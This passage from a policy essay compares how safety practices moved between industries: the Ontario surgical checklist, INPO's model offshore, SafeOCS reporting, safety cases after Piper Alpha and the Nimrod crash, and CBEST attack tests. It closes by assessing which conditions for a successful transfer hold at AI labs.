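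Ontario seems to have adopted only part of the airlines' approach. Airlines train crews together in simulators, test them regularly and can ground a pilot who ignores procedures. Ontario copied the checklist and required hospitals to report on its use, but hospitals could comply just by saying they had used it. Safety practices could be adopted just as incompletely in AI. A trial program at a lab that invites evaluators in may produce better results than a law that forces the same program on a reluctant company.

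### INPO's model in offshore drilling

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute, modeled partly on INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission reasoned that one careless company could ruin the whole industry's reputation.

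The commission specified what to copy. Chief executives should lead the institute, and it should audit companies and be able to reward and sanction them. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their directors and insurers. An outsider should evaluate the institute after five years, and if it was working, the government might make membership compulsory. Above all, the institute should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes many of the industry's safety standards but is also its main lobbying group.

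API had already announced a program that would borrow from the nuclear and chemical industries, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011). In March 2011 it created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization. API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews what the Center publishes (*Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, a chapter in a book edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023).

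| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from the industry's lobbying group | A unit of API |
| Membership | Every company that runs a commercial reactor | 18 companies in March 2021, including 11 of about 60 operators |
| Who inspects | INPO's own staff and people from other plants | Outside auditors that the Center accredits and operators hire |
| Ratings | A score from 1 to 5 for each plant | No comparable company score; publishes combined safety data |
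| Sanctions | Can suspend a member, which could threaten its insurance | No comparable threat; the government handles penalties |

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list in *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* five reasons a former head of INPO gave for the organization's success: committed chief executives, a focus on nuclear safety alone, industry support, accountability and independence. The Center most clearly lacks independence, because it is part of API. In 2016 the National Academies suggested that the Center could separate from API and become the body the commission had wanted, according to their *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*.

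The Center did improve one part of the system, the safety audits. After the spill, the government required offshore companies to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The first audits used such different methods that the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, could not judge how well many of the systems worked. The Center wrote standards for the auditors, and later audits were more consistent.

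But the audits still relied heavily on a checklist. In the third round, which covered 52 companies' systems, more than 60 percent of the deficiencies were in the same five areas that had caused trouble in the second, including equipment maintenance and hazard analysis. Half of all deficiencies involved companies not implementing their own policies. A review for the regulator recommended that auditors spend more time on the riskiest operations.

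The regulator's known penalties were mostly for late or missing documents. In 2013 it ordered five companies to stop operating because they had not submitted their audits and audit plans. That penalty was severe, but it is little evidence of how the regulator treats a company that submits a report describing serious problems.

Experts disagree about how much the reforms achieved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance continues" in the Gulf. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) is more favorable, noting that API saves the Center administrative costs and that the Center attracted smaller companies by cutting its membership fee to a nominal amount. Members now account for about 60 percent of production. In 2016, the Center's director argued that companies could use its tools without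 joining (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, Oil & Gas Journal).

Offshore work has become safer overall since 2010, but the 2023 review found "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture, according to Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon*. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the Center, because the government also reorganized the regulator and wrote new well-control rules, and major blowouts are too rare to show a trend. The view on Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, is that the Center has strengthened companies' management systems but has not gathered enough of the data needed to assess offshore safety.

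This transfer was incomplete even though the commission had told the industry which parts it would need. API had also spent years resisting compulsory safety management. Seven months before the spill, it told the government that such rules were unnecessary because the industry's record was excellent. An industry that designs its own copy of a safety practice may leave out the parts that would limit its freedom, and AI companies would be tempted to do the same.

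### Aviation's incident reports on oil rigs

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives about 100,000 reports a year. People who report an unintentional violation get some legal protection from punishment. The offshore regulator modeled its own reporting system, SafeOCS, on the aviation program.

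By July 2022, companies that accounted for 92 percent of offshore production were sharing incident data through SafeOCS, but workers still rarely reported to it directly. SafeOCS can keep a worker's name confidential, but it cannot protect someone who reports an incident that was partly their own fault. The 2023 National Academies report leaves open whether offshore companies can persuade people to report freely without the legal protections that aviation has.

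The missing protection is probably not the only reason for the difference, since aviation also has far more workers and has spent decades building trust in its system. Still, the comparison is a warning for AI, because a lab could send a regulator plenty of incident data while its engineers kept quiet about mistakes only they knew about.

### Safety cases on oil platforms and military aircraft

In July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The platform had a system of written permits meant to prevent crews from starting a pump under maintenance, but the night crew did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

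Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every platform have a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies the major hazards and shows that its equipment and management can control them. Large onshore chemical sites in Britain had been preparing similar documents since the mid-1980s. Cullen thought that detailed government rules went out of date and encouraged companies to aim for compliance instead of safety.

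Britain copied the safety case document and strengthened enforcement. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. From the mid-1990s, a platform could not legally operate unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

Since the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988, no fire or explosion on a British platform has killed nearly as many people, and reported leaks of oil and gas have fallen. Safety cases may have helped, but companies also installed better valves and replaced old equipment, and there was no comparison group. An accepted safety case did not guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007, the regulator inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found many in poor condition.

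The British military had a much worse experience. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case, completed only the year before, should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the actual safety case, had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified" without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's staff and its outside adviser did not notice this. Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to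 finish.

In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the Nimrod transfer was uninformed. The people involved produced a document that looked like a safety case without understanding that its purpose was to make them search for unknown dangers. The transfer was also incomplete, because military aviation had no independent regulator like the one for North Sea oil until Britain created one in 2010.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He thought the people who operated the aircraft should do more of the work of preparing them, and proposed the name "risk case" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. His advice applies well to AI labs, because a lab that writes a safety case after choosing a launch date has a strong reason to look only for evidence that supports the launch.

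### Bank-style attack tests in other sectors

CBEST, the Bank of England's program of realistic attacks on banks' live systems, spread quickly. Ofcom, Britain's telecommunications regulator, adapted it for phone and internet companies as TBEST, and the British government created GBEST for its own departments. In the Netherlands, a version called ZORRO tests hospitals.

These programs kept the most important parts of CBEST. The sectors also use similar computers and face similar attackers, so the transfer was a smaller change than moving a checklist from a cockpit to an operating room.

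Enforcement was weaker in telecommunications at first because companies joined TBEST voluntarily, but a 2021 law gave Ofcom the power to require security tests. A mistake while testing a phone network could also cut off emergency calls, a risk that may not arise when testing a bank.

There is much less evidence on whether the tests reduce successful attacks. The Bank of England publishes summaries of common weaknesses, such as poorly protected passwords and badly configured systems. These help other firms decide what to check but do not show whether tested firms became more secure. No public study seems to compare break-ins at tested and untested companies, in banking or in the sectors that copied its tests.

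Regulators could learn more by repeating a test at the same company and measuring how long the security team took to notice the intruder each time. Shorter detection times would be a better sign of progress than more completed tests.

### Which conditions AI labs meet

Most of the disappointing transfers were incomplete. The borrower copied the visible part, such as a list, a document or an organization, but left out the training, legal protection or outside pressure that had supported it. These omissions make it harder to tell whether a practice was also unsuited to its new industry. Offshore drilling may be one such mismatch, since oil companies, like AI labs, rely on many contractors and compete with one another, while most of the nuclear utilities that founded INPO did not.

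The cases suggest six conditions for a successful transfer. They are tentative, because the cases are few and differ in many ways.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does it hold at AI labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can enforce the practice | British platforms needed an accepted safety case; Ontario relied on hospitals' own reports | Partly. New York can seek fines from January 2027, but the White House Accord is voluntary |
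| The checker is independent | Britain moved offshore safety away from the department promoting oil; API kept control of the Center | Partly. METR can publish without a veto, but Anthropic can end its access |
| Staff understand and accept the practice | Surgical deaths fell at South Carolina hospitals that completed training | Uncertain. Many researchers support outside evaluators, but strict security would slow their work |
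| Failures become visible quickly | Attack tests reveal weaknesses within months; the Nimrod's flaw stayed hidden for decades | Yes for staged attacks and broken monitors; no for secret theft or a rare catastrophe |
| People can report mistakes safely | Aviation protects people who report; offshore workers rarely report directly | Partly. California protects some disclosures, but perhaps not those to METR |
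| Every company that could cause a disaster takes part | INPO includes every reactor operator; most offshore operators stayed out of the Center | No. Six companies signed the Accord, and foreign developers did not |

Only one row has a clear "yes", and only for some kinds of failure. This is a reason to borrow attack tests first, since a lab can learn within weeks whether its staff noticed an intruder. It is also a reason to be cautious about safety cases, because a bad one can look convincing until something goes wrong.

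Labs and governments can change several of the other answers. For example, a law could stop a lab from ending an evaluator's access. Getting every developer to take part would be much harder because it would need agreement between countries.

No controlled study of moving these practices to AI labs appears to exist. There are too few leading labs to put some under bank-style supervision and leave enough others for comparison. But a lab could copy the design of the Norwegian checklist trial by introducing a new rule, such as requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes, to its research teams in random order. Testers would secretly plant the same number of unsafe changes in every team's work and count how many got through. Teams still waiting for the rule would provide the comparison, although they might hear about it from colleagues and become more careful before it applied to them.
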